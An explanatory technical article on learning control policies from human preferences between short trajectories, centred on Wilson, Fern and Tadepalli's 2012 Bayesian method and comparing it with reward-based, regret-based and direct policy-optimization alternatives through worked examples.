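# Bayesian policy learning from trajectory preference queries

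## The problem: learning a policy from comparisons of short trajectories

Bayesian policy learning from trajectory preference queries teaches a program to control something, such as a robot or a simulated vehicle, when nobody has written down how to score its performance. The program shows a person two short runs of behaviour that begin in the same situation, and the person says which is better. The program uses the answers to build a probability distribution over the ways of behaving that the person might have in mind. It uses that distribution to pick the next pair of runs and, at the end, to choose how to behave. *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, 2012) introduced the method.

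Learning a policy from comparisons of short trajectories is a problem in preference-based reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Preference-based reinforcement learning uses comparisons instead of a numerical reward.

### A car in a valley

A standard exercise in the field illustrates most of the terms. A car sits at the bottom of a valley and has to reach a flag on the hill to its right, but its engine is too weak to drive straight up. Gymnasium's *Mountain Car*, the documentation of a widely used software version, describes the car at any moment by two numbers, a position between −1.2 and 0.6 and a velocity between −0.07 and 0.07, which together are the *state*. The *actions* are to accelerate left, accelerate right or do neither. In one time step the engine can change the velocity by 0.001, while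 gravity can change it by up to 0.0025 where the slope is steepest. The car therefore has to back up the left-hand hill and gain speed on the way down.

A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state, usually with some randomness. A *reward* is a number attached to each step. Gymnasium's version gives −1 for every step, so a car that arrives sooner collects a higher total. The value of a policy is its expected total reward over a whole episode. In Wilson and colleagues' setting, the learner never sees the reward. The experimenters use it only afterwards, to measure how good the learned policy is.

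Their experiments use a *softmax policy*. The designer first chooses a list of features φ(s), which are numbers computed from the state s. For the car there are eight: position x, velocity v, and the terms x², x³, xv, x²v, x³v and v². Each action a has its own list of weights θ_a, one weight per feature, and the policy picks action a with probability

P(a | s, θ) = exp(φ(s)·θ_a) / Σ_b exp(φ(s)·θ_b),

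where the sum in the denominator runs over all the actions. Their car has two actions, left and right, so the *policy parameters* θ are 16 numbers in all. To see what such numbers do, rescale the velocity to run from −1 to 1, give it a weight of +3 for pushing right and −3 for pushing left, and set every other weight to zero. A car moving right at full speed now pushes right with probability 0.998, and at a tenth of full speed with probability 0.65. When it rolls left, it favours left by the same margins. The rule behind these weights, to push whichever way the car is already moving, is the one that rocks it out of the valley. Only the difference between the two lists of weights affects behaviour, so many settings of θ describe the same policy.

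A *trajectory* of length K is the alternating sequence of states and actions over K steps, from the start state to the last state. Its probability under a policy is a product over the steps, where each step contributes the probability that the policy picks the recorded action times the probability that the recorded next state follows. Different policies tend to produce different trajectories, so preferences between trajectories can carry information about policies.

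### Beliefs about a policy

The method assumes that the expert (the person answering) has some *target policy* θ* in mind. The learner does not know θ*, so it keeps a probability for every candidate. Its beliefs before any answer form the *prior*, here a bell curve around zero for each weight, which favours policies with small weights. The *likelihood* is the probability of the answer that the expert actually gave, supposing that a particular candidate were the target. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood of every answer so far, and rescaling so that the total is one, gives the *posterior*:

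P(θ | D) ∝ P(θ) × Π P(answer | query, θ),

with D standing for the queries and answers collected to date.

Suppose there are only two candidate policies, equally probable at the start, and the answer to a query has probability 0.9 if the first is the target and 0.3 if the second is. The posterior probability of the first is then 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3), or 0.75. The same rule applies with 16 continuous parameters, but the sum in the denominator becomes an integral with no simple formula, so the learner has to approximate the posterior by sampling. The likelihood that Wilson and colleagues use depends on how closely each trajectory resembles what the candidate policy would have done from the same starting state.

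An answer to a two-way question gives at most one bit of information, so a learner that chooses its questions poorly will need many answers. In *active learning*, the learner chooses its own questions based on what it already believes.

### Why ask for comparisons

Reward functions are hard to write. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that is rewarded when its camera sees no more dirt, and that may just cover the dirt up. In its other example, cancer treatment, a patient's death should count as infinitely bad, but standard algorithms can't handle infinite values, so someone has to make up a finite one. *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2012) had already made the more general point that in many domains people set the numbers arbitrarily,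 to suit the algorithm.

A person can instead demonstrate the task, and the program can imitate the demonstration or infer from it what reward the demonstrator was pursuing. Both methods require someone who can perform the task. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of robots with many joints and bodies unlike a human's, which are hard to demonstrate with. *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011) gives the example of a swarm of small robots, where a person can hardly act as one of the robots and usually does not know what that robot should do.

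In such cases a person may still recognise good behaviour on seeing it, and Wilson and colleagues start from that observation. *Interactive Robot Education* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag) calls comparison the least demanding of the three kinds of help, because the expert supplies only a few bits of information. *PAWS* (Taranovic, Celik and colleagues, 2026) still introduces the field with the same two advantages, that nobody has to design a reward or provide expert demonstrations.

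The evidence that comparisons are easier to give than scores is decent but partial. Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents on the judgements of non-experts. They report from experience, not measurement, that people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. They did measure how useful each kind of answer is to the learner, using a program that gave flawless answers of both kinds. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, probably because the size of the rewards varied so widely. On the Atari games, neither kind was consistently better.

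An expert could also compare single actions or single states. Wirth and colleagues argue that whole trajectories are easiest for the expert to compare, because the expert can judge what happened without predicting what an action will lead to. This makes the learner's task harder, since it has to work out which steps of a trajectory led to the preference.

### Short clips from a common start

Wilson and colleagues define a *trajectory preference query* as a pair of K-step trajectories that begin in the same state, with K typically much smaller than the length of an episode. The trajectories share a starting state because otherwise, as Wirth and colleagues explain, a preference might reflect only a better starting point, for example if one trajectory began near the flag and the other at the bottom of the valley.

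K is 10 for the car and 300 for a simulated bicycle, which is a few seconds of riding on that simulator's fine time scale. Wilson and colleagues favor such short clips because they are convenient for the expert, calling them "intuitive and manageable". Their own experiments could not test this, since a program answered every query, but later work by Christiano and colleagues offers some evidence. Their contractors watched clips of one to two seconds and took three to five seconds on average to answer. Longer clips helped the learner more per clip but less per frame. Very short clips wasted effort, because raters needed a while to understand the situation. With human answers, their learner never got past the first level of the Atari game Qbert, and they suspect that short clips of that game are confusing to judge.

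When trajectories are short, the expert's answer also depends on how they interpret the question. Suppose the car is at the bottom of the valley, rolling slowly to the left. In one clip it pushes left and climbs the hill opposite the flag, and in the other it pushes right and brakes. With Gymnasium's constants, the two cars end up only about 0.1 apart after ten steps, on a track 1.8 long. Someone who judges by distance to the flag will choose the braking car, while someone who knows that the car must build momentum by first climbing the opposite hill will choose the other. Wilson and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by asking which trajectory is most similar to the target behaviour. This works for an expert who has a specific way of driving in mind, but it is less clear how to answer if the expert knows only that the car should reach the flag.

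In 2011, Akrour and colleagues asked an expert to rank whole behaviours. A run in their maze task lasted 2,000 steps, and the expert ranked it against earlier runs. Wilson and colleagues describe that expert as judging approximate "state visitation densities" (the share of time spent in each state). This seems unfair, because the expert only had to say which run was better, and the learner computed the time shares itself. Akrour and colleagues did concede that an expert may like only part of a run, and short clips let the expert express that preference.

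### The loop

Leaving aside the details of each step, the procedure runs as follows.

1. The learner draws a start state from a *start-state distribution* that the designer has supplied.
2. It draws two sets of policy parameters from the current posterior, which before the first answer is just the prior.
3. It runs each of the two policies in a simulator for K steps from that start state.
4. It decides whether to ask about the resulting pair. One selection rule asks if the two policies behave differently enough; another collects a batch of candidate pairs and picks the one whose answer should change the posterior most.
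5. The expert sees the chosen pair and says which trajectory is preferred.
6. The learner adds the answer to its data, updates the posterior and starts again.

After the last query, the learner draws a large sample of policies from the posterior and returns the one with the highest posterior density, the *MAP policy* (for "maximum a posteriori"). It never estimates a reward and then trains a policy to maximize it. Because answers are harder to obtain than simulated steps, the measure of success is how few queries the learner needs before its policy performs about as well as the expert's.

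The loop needs a simulator that can start in any state the learner chooses and run any policy from there. Akrour and colleagues had set out to avoid simulators, because simulating a swarm takes a lot of computation and individual robots differ in ways a simulator misses. Wirth and colleagues knew of no algorithm that could handle different starting states. In the same year, Christiano and colleagues kept the paired clips but did not assume that they could reset the system at will, so their clips generally start from different states. They report that learning still succeeded, so a common starting state may be less necessary than it seemed.

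The start-state distribution can encode knowledge of the task, for instance by excluding states in which the bicycle has already crashed, or it can be uniform within bounds on each state variable. A uniform distribution suits a car with two state variables, but in the high-dimensional problems that Christiano and colleagues study, the system could never reach a state picked at random.

The designer also has to supply policy features for which some setting of the weights produces good behaviour. Finally, the designer has to supply a distance between states and between actions, which the likelihood uses to measure how similar two trajectories are. Wilson and colleagues use Euclidean distance, but Wirth and colleagues object that in many domains a meaningful distance is hard to define and requires a lot of domain knowledge. The designer doesn't have to write a reward function, but still has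 to describe part of the task through the features and the distance.

### The 2012 paper and its neighbours

The method appeared while several groups were trying to combine preferences with reinforcement learning. In 2011, Akrour and colleagues published their swarm-robot work, and Cheng, Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and Park published *Preference-Based Policy Iteration*, in which the learner ranks the actions available in a state. Wilson and colleagues distinguished their own work from *Preference-Based Policy Iteration* because, they said, it involves no dialogue with an expert and relies on a known reward function. In *APRIL*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) added active learning to their earlier scheme.

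Akrour and colleagues, like most researchers since, have the learner use the answers to estimate how good a run is, then search for a policy whose runs score well. Wilson and colleagues skip the estimate and treat each answer as evidence about the policy itself. In their 2017 survey of the field, Wirth and colleagues found two approaches that learn a policy directly. One ranks candidate policies against each other. The other puts a probability distribution over policies, and for that they cite only the 2012 paper by Wilson and colleagues.

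Later researchers have mostly adopted parts of the method. Christiano and colleagues write that their way of collecting feedback "closely follows" Wilson and colleagues, but they fit a reward function with neural networks and train a policy on it. Researchers still use Bayesian methods with trajectory comparisons, but to infer quantities other than the policy. *CRED* (2026) uses a posterior over the weights of a reward function, and *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (2025) uses one over the reward and the dynamics of the environment.

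The case for a posterior over policies thus rests largely on one nine-page paper and its four simulated control tasks. In all four, the queries were answered by a *synthetic expert*, a program that knew the target policy. *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning: A Preliminary Survey* (Wirth and Fürnkranz, 2013) pointed this out a year later.

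## How an answer becomes evidence: distance to a target policy

The learner uses the expert's preference between two clips to update its beliefs about policy parameters. Wilson and colleagues define the likelihood for this update, the *response model*, which calculates the probability of the expert's answer from how closely each clip resembles a candidate policy's behaviour.

### Distance from a clip to a policy

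The model starts from a distance between two single moments. Write [s, a] for the state and action at one time step. The distance between two such pairs is

k([s, a], [s′, a′]) = ‖s − s′‖ + ‖a − a′‖,

where ‖·‖ is ordinary straight-line, or Euclidean, length: take the difference in each coordinate, square the differences, add them and take the square root. The *dissimilarity* of two trajectories ξi and ξj is the sum of these distances over the time steps:

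f(ξi, ξj) = Σ_t k([s_{i,t}, a_{i,t}], [s_{j,t}, a_{j,t}]), for t = 0 to K.

Suppose the car from the previous section is at rest at the bottom of the valley. It pushes right for ten steps in one clip and left for ten steps in the other. If the designer codes the two actions as +1 and −1, the actions differ by 2 at each step, which adds 20 to the dissimilarity. The states start out identical and drift apart slowly. With Gymnasium's constants, the state terms add about 0.44, so the dissimilarity is about 20.44.

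This sum compares behaviour and ignores the parameters that produced it, which is sensible because very different parameters can produce much the same driving. The same three researchers saw this in a separate project on tuning policies from observed rewards, *Using Trajectory Data to Improve Bayesian Optimization for Reinforcement Learning* (Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, 2014). There, a learner that compared Mountain Car policies by their parameters kept trying "unrelated" policies that turned out to produce similar action sequences.

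The sum also compares the clips step by step, so if two cyclists wobble in the same way but one starts half a cycle later, their clips count as very dissimilar.

A softmax policy acts partly at random, so it has no single trajectory to compare a clip with. Wilson and colleagues therefore take an average. Let ξ* be a random trajectory that the target policy θ* generates from the clip's starting state. The expected dissimilarity is

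d(ξi, θ*) = E[f(ξi, ξ*)].

The learner can estimate d for any candidate by running that candidate in the simulator a number of times and averaging the dissimilarities. Finally, it compares the two clips:

f*(ξi, ξj, θ*) = d(ξj, θ*) − d(ξi, θ*).

f* is the distance for ξj minus the distance for ξi, so it is positive when ξi is closer to the target. If the target always pushes right, the clip of the car pushing right has d = 0, the other has d = 20.44, and f* is 20.44 in favour of pushing right.

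The magnitude of f* is at most the dissimilarity between the two clips, for any candidate. This follows from the triangle inequality, because going from ξ* to ξj through ξi can't be shorter than going directly. If the two clips are nearly identical, f* is therefore near zero for every candidate, and the answer hardly helps to tell the candidates apart.

### From a distance to a probability

People make mistakes, especially when two clips are hard to tell apart. In the model, the expert compares f* with a random error ε and chooses ξi if f* > ε. The error comes from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σr, the *noise scale*, which sets how large a difference has to be before the expert reliably notices it. The probability that the expert prefers ξi is then

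P(ξi preferred | θ*) = Φ(f*(ξi, ξj, θ*) / σr),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. When f* is zero, the answer is a coin toss. When f* equals one noise scale, the expert picks the closer clip 84 percent of the time, and at two noise scales 98 percent. Statisticians call this use of Φ a *probit* model.

Wilson and colleagues borrow this step from Chu and Ghahramani's *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2005), which models preferences between items such as documents. In that model, each item has a hidden value, and the person picks the item whose value is higher after independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to each. The difference between the two errors has standard deviation √2σ, so the probability of preferring v to u is Φ((f(v) − f(u)) / (√2σ)). Wilson and colleagues add a single error with standard deviation σr to the difference,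 so their formula has no √2. The two versions agree if σr = √2σ.

The formula is much older than machine learning. Chu and Ghahramani do not cite its source, but *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) and *Scalable Bayesian Preference Learning for Crowds* (2019) both identify it as the Thurstone–Mosteller model. The psychologist Louis Thurstone wanted to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of handwriting. His paper *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) starts from the fact that an observer who compares the same two specimens repeatedly does not always give the same answer. Thurstone supposed that the impression each specimen makes fluctuates, and he defined the scale of excellence so that the fluctuations follow a bell curve. In the simplest version of the law, Case V, all specimens fluctuate equally and independently. If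 one specimen then wins 84 percent of the comparisons, it lies 1.41 standard deviations of a single impression above the other, which is the same √2 as in the formula.

Thurstone's full law lets each specimen have its own spread and lets the two impressions in a comparison be correlated. He recommended the simplified Case V only for "rather coarse scaling". Wilson and colleagues make a similar simplification by using one σr for every query, so a confusing pair of clips gets the same noise as a clear one. Thurstone could estimate how often a specimen won by asking many times. A learner that tries to ask as few questions as possible usually gets one answer per pair, so it has to assume the shape of the curve.

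The response model's other assumption, that people prefer whatever is nearest to their ideal, also has a precedent in psychology. *Ranking patterns of the unfolding model and arrangements* describes Clyde Coombs's unfolding model, in which each person has an *ideal point* and ranks objects by their distance from it. Wilson and colleagues cite neither Thurstone nor Coombs, but their model in effect combines their ideas, with a policy's random behaviour in place of the ideal point.

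*As you like it* (2018) points out that in an ideal-point model, too much of a feature can be as undesirable as too little. For trajectories, this means that the expert can never prefer a clip because it improves on the target. Suppose the target policy would have the car moving right at 0.020 by the end of a clip, and the two clips being compared reach 0.030 and 0.012. Someone who wants the car to get out of the valley may well prefer the faster one, but the model ranks the slower one higher because it is closer to the target. *As you like it* cites evidence that ideal-point models capture people's choices more accurately than factorization models, in which more of a feature does not turn from good to bad. That is some support for the general idea, but choosing a product to suit one's taste is quite different from judging whether a car is driving well.

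### An update with two candidates

Suppose only two policies, A and B, could be the target, and the learner considers them equally likely. The learner shows clips ξi and ξj to the expert, who says that ξi is better. The calculation below sets the noise scale to 1.

| Candidate | d(ξi, θ) | d(ξj, θ) | f* | Probability of this answer | Belief before | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.841 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
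| B | 2.5 | 2.0 | −0.5 | 0.309 | 0.50 | 0.27 |

The last column comes from Bayes' rule, 0.841 / (0.841 + 0.309) = 0.73. The opposite answer has probability 0.159 under A and 0.691 under B, so it would have moved the learner further, lowering the probability of A to 0.19. The shift is larger because that answer was less likely under the learner's prior, with a probability of 0.425. If a second query has the same f* values and the expert again chooses the first clip, the probability of A rises to 0.88, assuming the two errors are independent.

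The 2017 survey by Wirth and colleagues has a sign error in its equation for this method. They correctly write that the likelihood is high when a policy's trajectories are close to the preferred one. But their equation 4 reverses the 2012 paper's correct order of subtraction, so it gives the higher probability to the trajectory that is further away. In the example above, this would turn 0.841 into 0.159 and 0.309 into 0.691, and the learner would conclude from the same answer that B was probably the target. Equation 4 also has √2 in the denominator, as in Chu and Ghahramani's version, which is harmless.

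Only the difference between the two distances enters the update. A third candidate, C, could behave nothing like either clip, with d(ξi, θ) = 11 and d(ξj, θ) = 12. Its f* is also 1, so this answer supports C and A equally. The learner has to rely on the prior and other queries to rule C out.

An, Zuo and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*, ran into the same problem when they revived the idea that a good policy should be closer to the preferred clip. Their first formula, which uses a logistic curve in place of Φ, did not penalize a policy for straying from the preferred clip as long as it strayed equally far from the other. They fixed this by multiplying the distance to the losing clip by a factor λ between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.5, the curve's input is 0.5 × 2 − 1 = 0 for A, but 0.5 × 12 − 11 = −5 for C. The fix works for An and colleagues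 because they search for one high-scoring policy. It would not work directly for a Bayesian learner, because with λ below 1 the probabilities of the two answers no longer add up to one.

An and colleagues also provide some evidence that closeness is a usable signal when people answer the queries. They trained simulated robots on between 100 and 500 human comparisons per task, and their method matched or beat existing preference-based methods on every task. The people judged against a list of desirable behaviours, such as keeping balance, and had no target policy to compare with. This suggests that a learner can benefit from treating preferences as closeness even if people don't judge that way. The results are weaker evidence for the 2012 model, because An and colleagues measure closeness differently and also train a separate predictor to label further pairs.

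### Choosing the distance

The dissimilarity in the car example also depends heavily on the units. Of the total of 20.44, the actions account for 20. With that coding, the model describes an expert who judges almost entirely by which way the engine pushes, although a viewer would mostly see the car's motion. If the designer codes the actions as 0 and 1, they contribute 10. If the designer rescales position and velocity so that each runs from −1 to 1, the states contribute about 1.5 instead of 0.44, and velocity now matters more than position. Wilson and colleagues report neither how they coded the actions nor whether they scaled the states.

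These choices also change how reliable the expert appears. Only the ratio f*/σr enters the formula, so multiplying every distance by ten has the same effect as dividing the noise scale by ten. With a noise scale of 1, an expert whose target always pushes right, and who judges only by the car's motion, would pick the correct clip about 67 percent of the time. If the expert also judges by the actions, the probability of a mistake under the model is practically zero.

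The same difficulty is more severe for the simulated bicycle. At each step the rider can turn the handlebars with a torque of −1 or 1, shift in the saddle by −0.02 or 0.02, or do nothing. If these numbers are used directly, steering left and steering right are 2 apart, but leaning left and leaning right are only 0.04 apart. The bicycle falls when it tilts more than π/15 from upright. That angle is 0.21 in radians, about a tenth of the difference between steering left and right, but 12 in degrees, six times that difference. In *Important Metric Spaces for Motion Planning* (2020), part of a textbook on planning for robots, LaValle uses the same switch between radians and degrees to show how changing units produces a very different distance. LaValle adds in *Distance and volume in X* (2020) that velocities make it even harder to choose meaningful weights.

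Even with well-chosen units, straight-line distance can be a poor measure of how much two states differ for a task. A bicycle tilted by 0.20 radians can still be ridden, while one tilted by 0.22 has fallen, yet the two states are only 0.02 apart. Straight-line distance can also exaggerate small differences between angles, because angles wrap around. Suppose a simulator measures the swinging acrobot's first joint from hanging straight down and stores angles between −π and π. The stored angle then jumps between π and −π at the handstand position. Two acrobots at 3.10 and −3.10 are only 0.08 radians apart, but subtracting the stored angles gives 6.2.

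Wirth and colleagues consider Euclidean distance hard to use when the state has many continuous dimensions, and they note that when states are discrete it may be hard to define any suitable distance at all. Wilson and colleagues chose Euclidean distance for simplicity, and their model accepts more sophisticated distances. The formulas for d and f* do not require Euclidean distance, but a badly chosen distance distorts every update.

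There are several ways to reduce the burden:

- **Measure movement in the world.** LaValle describes a distance between two positions of a robot that equals the furthest any part of its body has to move from one to the other. This puts turning and sliding in the same unit, and is closer to what an onlooker sees. However, LaValle knows of no efficient way to compute it for most robots.
- **Learn the distance from the answers.** Xu and Davenport (2020), in *Simultaneous Preference and Metric Learning from Paired Comparisons*, estimate a person's ideal point together with a distance that can weight features differently and let them interact. But this gives the learner more to find out. *Metric Learning from Limited Pairwise Preference Comparisons* (2024) notes that even when the distance is known, the number of comparisons needed to locate one person's ideal point grows at least in proportion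 to the number of dimensions. It asks whether many people who share a distance can make up for giving few answers each, whereas the 2012 learner has one expert.
- **Compare only actions.** An and colleagues look at each state in a clip and ask how far the policy's action there would be from the one in the clip. They need no distance between states and no simulator for this step, but they still need a distance between actions.
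- **Use probabilities.** In their work on tuning policies, Wilson and colleagues compared two policies by how much more likely each was than the other to produce the observed trajectories. The probabilities of the state transitions cancel, which leaves only the probabilities of the actions, so units do not matter. They had submitted that paper in January 2012, the year their preference method appeared. The measure works only for policies that act partly at random, and they warn that it can exaggerate differences.

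### A target that acts at random

Averaging over the target's random behaviour has an odd consequence, whatever the units. Suppose the target policy ends each run at one of the three corners of an equilateral triangle, each with probability one third. Each corner is at distance 1 from the centre and √3, or about 1.732, from the other two corners. Only the final position counts, and the two clips being compared end at a corner and at the centre.

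The centre is at distance 1 from wherever the target policy ends up, so its expected distance is 1. A corner is at distance 0 a third of the time and 1.732 otherwise, which averages 1.155. The centre is therefore closer to the target policy on average, even though the target policy never goes there. With a noise scale of 1, the model gives the expert a 56 percent chance of preferring the centre. If the clips stay at those points for ten steps and the distances add up, the chance rises to 94 percent.

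A similar case could easily come up in driving. Suppose the target passes a tree one metre to the left or one metre to the right, with equal probability. Driving into the tree and passing it on the left both have an expected distance of 1, so the model gives each an equal probability of being chosen.

A learner can often recover from this. Suppose it is deciding between the three-corner target and a policy that always goes to the first corner. A sensible expert with the three-corner target prefers each corner in turn to the centre. After the answer about the first corner, the learner assigns probability 0.66 to the wrong policy. After the answers about the other two corners, it assigns 0.65 to the correct one. The problem also disappears if the target ends at one corner more than 42 percent of the time, because that corner is then closer to the target than the centre is.

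Judging a clip by its probability under the target would avoid the oddity. Wirth and colleagues state the general aim of preference-based learning in terms of probability, where a policy satisfies a preference if it is more likely to produce the preferred trajectory than the other one. The target reaches each corner with probability one third and the centre with probability zero, so every corner is preferred to the centre. But probability can fail to distinguish a near miss from a far one. If a target always stops exactly at one corner, clips that end 0.1 and 0.5 away both have probability zero, and a preference between them would reveal nothing about the target. Distance lets the learner use such answers early in learning, when most clips look little like the target.

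## Other models of what a preference means

Wilson and colleagues assume that the preferred clip is probably the one closer to what the target policy would have done. Most other researchers assume that the person values certain things and prefers the clip that has more of them. The choice of model determines what the learner forms beliefs about, and in some cases it reverses what an answer means.

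### Valuing what happens in a run

The simplest alternative scores a run by a weighted sum of its features. In *APRIL*, their 2012 work, Akrour and colleagues use features that describe how a robot spends its time. The program sorts the robot's sensor and motor readings into clusters, and describes each trajectory by a list u of the shares of time spent in each cluster. The utility of the trajectory is

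J(u) = Σ_k w_k u_k,

and the expert is assumed to prefer the run with the higher utility. The unknowns are the weights w, one per cluster. The learner considers all the weights that agree with the expert's rankings so far, and then looks for a policy whose runs score well.

Later researchers in robotics put a posterior over such weights, as *CRED* does. A common likelihood is

P(ξi preferred | w) = logistic(w·(u_i − u_j)), where logistic(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

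Once the features of the two clips are known, testing a new candidate w takes only one multiplication per feature. Brown and Niekum (2019) point out in *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* that inferring a reward from demonstrations with Bayesian methods requires solving a whole control problem for every posterior sample, and they turned to preferences to avoid this.

A *Gaussian process* does without the weighted sum. It is a probability distribution over functions, under which inputs that lie close together tend to have similar values. Kupcsik and colleagues used one in 2015 to learn how good each setting of a robot's policy parameters is. With Chu and Ghahramani's formula, the likelihood for two settings is

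P(θi preferred | g) = Φ((g(θi) − g(θj)) / (√2σ)),

where g(θ) is the unknown value of the policy with parameters θ. The posterior here ranges over value functions g, whereas Wilson and colleagues' posterior ranges over the settings θ that might be the target.

A Gaussian process over parameters works well only if similar parameters produce similarly good behaviour. Akrour and colleagues report that this condition did not hold in their earlier experiments with neural networks. A small change in the weights can make a robot turn left instead of right at an obstacle, which changes the rest of the run. The 2012 method largely avoids this problem because its likelihood compares trajectories rather than parameters.

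### Adding up rewards, and counting what was lost

Christiano and colleagues assign a reward r to each step and assume that the person compares the totals:

P(ξi preferred | r) = logistic(Σ r(ξi) − Σ r(ξj)).

The unknown is the reward function. The method fits several neural networks to resampled versions of the data and averages their predictions, instead of computing a posterior over the reward function.

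A clip's *partial return*, the total reward within it, excludes whatever happens after the clip ends. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give the example of a clip in which a car speeds towards a brick wall. The clip stops just before the crash, so the car has not yet lost any reward. In a second clip, a car escapes a crash but scrapes the wall and loses some reward. The first clip has the higher partial return, although most people would probably prefer the second.

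Their alternative is *regret*, the amount of reward that the actions in a clip gave up compared with acting optimally. Let V*(s) be the expected total reward from state s under the best possible policy, and Q*(s, a) the same after first taking action a. Then

regret(ξ) = Σ_t [V*(s_t) − Q*(s_t, a_t)],

P(ξi preferred | r) = logistic(regret(ξj) − regret(ξi)).

The unknown is still a reward function, since V* and Q* follow from the reward and the environment's dynamics. If the dynamics are deterministic and both clips start in the same state, the person is in effect comparing the clips by the reward earned in each plus the best reward still available after it ends.

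Regret and the 2012 distance both measure how far a clip departs from an ideal, but the distance is measured in position, velocity and action, and regret in lost reward. If the target always passes a tree on the left, and passing on the right is just as good, a clip that passes on the right has zero regret but a large distance.

### A car that beats the target

The models also differ when a clip is better than the target policy. Suppose a simplified car starts 0.30 from the flag, moves up to 0.05 at each step, and stops when it reaches the flag. It gets a reward of −1 for each step until then. The target policy moves 0.03 per step and arrives after ten steps. The person sees a fast car that moves 0.05 per step and arrives after six, and a slow car that moves 0.025 per step and arrives after twelve.

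If the distance counts only position, the fast car's total distance from the target over twelve steps is 0.60, and the slow car's is 0.30. The table gives the probability that the person chooses the fast car, with a noise scale of 1 for the distance model.

| Model | Clips of 12 steps | Clips of 5 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the target | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Summed reward | 0.998 | 0.50 |
| Regret | 0.998 | 0.95 |

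With twelve-step clips, both cars reach the flag, and regret and summed reward predict the same preference. With five-step clips, neither car arrives, so each has a total of −5 and summed reward predicts that the two clips are equally likely to be preferred. Regret still predicts a preference for the fast car, because it needs one more step to reach the flag while the slow car needs at least four. Christiano and colleagues found such ties in Atari games with rare rewards, where two clips fairly often both had a total of zero.

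The distance model favours the slow car only because the target is slower than it could be. If the target also moved 0.05 per step, the model would favour the fast car, with probability 0.65 for five-step clips and 0.82 for twelve-step clips. Wilson and colleagues designed their targets by hand to be nearly optimal, so this disagreement could rarely arise in their experiments.

If the expert answers by comparing clips with a target, a learner that uses the distance model therefore aims no higher than that target. An expert who judges by arrival time instead will choose the fast car, which shifts the learner's belief towards faster targets. With the five-step clips, every candidate that moves more than 0.0375 per step becomes more probable relative to those that move less. This shift is useful even though the distance model is wrong about how the expert judges. But the learner cannot infer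 that going faster than both clips would be better still. If the faster of the two cars had moved only 0.04 per step, a candidate that moves 0.05 would get the same likelihood as one that moves 0.04.

### Regret without a reward function

Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, found a way to write the regret model in terms of a policy alone. They assume that the expert's ideal policy maximizes reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably, with a number α setting the size of the bonus. For such a policy, the *advantage* A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s), which is regret with the sign reversed, satisfies

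A*(s, a) = α log π*(a | s).

An action that the ideal policy would rarely take is therefore one that loses a lot of reward. Substituting this into the regret model gives

P(ξi preferred | π*) = logistic(α Σ_t γ^t log π*(a_{i,t} | s_{i,t}) − α Σ_t γ^t log π*(a_{j,t} | s_{j,t})),

where γ is a discount factor that gives later steps less weight. The reward has disappeared, and the unknown is the policy.

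In a one-step example with α = 1, the car with the hand-set weights is moving right at a tenth of its top speed. It pushes right with probability 0.65 and left with probability 0.35. If one clip shows a push to the right and the other a push to the left, then under the formula the expert prefers the push to the right with probability 0.65 / (0.65 + 0.35), or 65 percent. At top speed, this probability is 99.8 percent.

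This formula could directly replace the 2012 response model. It gives the probability of each answer for any candidate θ, and the two probabilities add up to one, so a learner could multiply it by a prior and sample from the posterior. For a softmax policy, log π has an explicit formula. The learner could evaluate a candidate without simulating runs or measuring distances between states, and the clips would not have to start in the same state.

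Hejna and colleagues look for a single best policy instead. They prove that their method finds the optimal policy given unlimited answers generated by the regret model. With limited data, many policies can fit the answers equally well, including some that favour actions no clip contains. They break such ties by giving the losing clip less weight, using the factor λ from An and colleagues. A Bayesian version would have to break them through the prior.

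Their main tests used six simulated robot-arm tasks, and a program labelled the clips according to estimated regret. The method beat earlier ones on five of the six tasks when it worked from state measurements and had one comparison for every two clips. As in Wilson and colleagues' experiments, the answers came from the model that the learner assumed, so the results don't show how people answer.

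### Scoring a policy against the preferred clip

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues doubted whether the 2012 method would work on complex tasks or with real human feedback. Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization (DPPO), by An and colleagues, is the nearest thing to a test. It defines the distance between a policy π and a clip ξ as

d(π, ξ) = the mean over time steps of E‖ã_t − a_t‖,

where a_t is the action in the clip and ã_t is an action that the policy would take in the same state. If the person preferred ξi to ξj, the policy's score on that comparison is

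log [exp(−d(π, ξi)) / (exp(−d(π, ξi)) + exp(−λ d(π, ξj)))].

An and colleagues say the 2012 paper, like theirs, uses trajectory distance to optimize a policy directly. They object that its method needs a common starting state and fresh runs of the policy being trained, which makes it hard to use recorded data.

The two distances can differ a lot because the 2012 distance compares whole runs, while DPPO compares single actions. Suppose a candidate policy for riding a bicycle would make one bad lean early in a 300-step clip and fall. The 2012 distance includes everything that follows from the fall, but DPPO counts only one wrong action in 300 if the policy would have acted correctly in the clip's other states.

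DPPO is mathematically much closer to Contrastive Preference Learning. If a policy picks actions from a bell curve of fixed width around a preferred action, the logarithm of an action's probability is a constant minus a multiple of its squared distance from that preferred action. Contrastive Preference Learning then compares clips by the squared distances between their actions and the policy's, where DPPO uses plain distances. The resulting formulas are nearly the same, although DPPO starts from closeness and Contrastive Preference Learning starts from regret.

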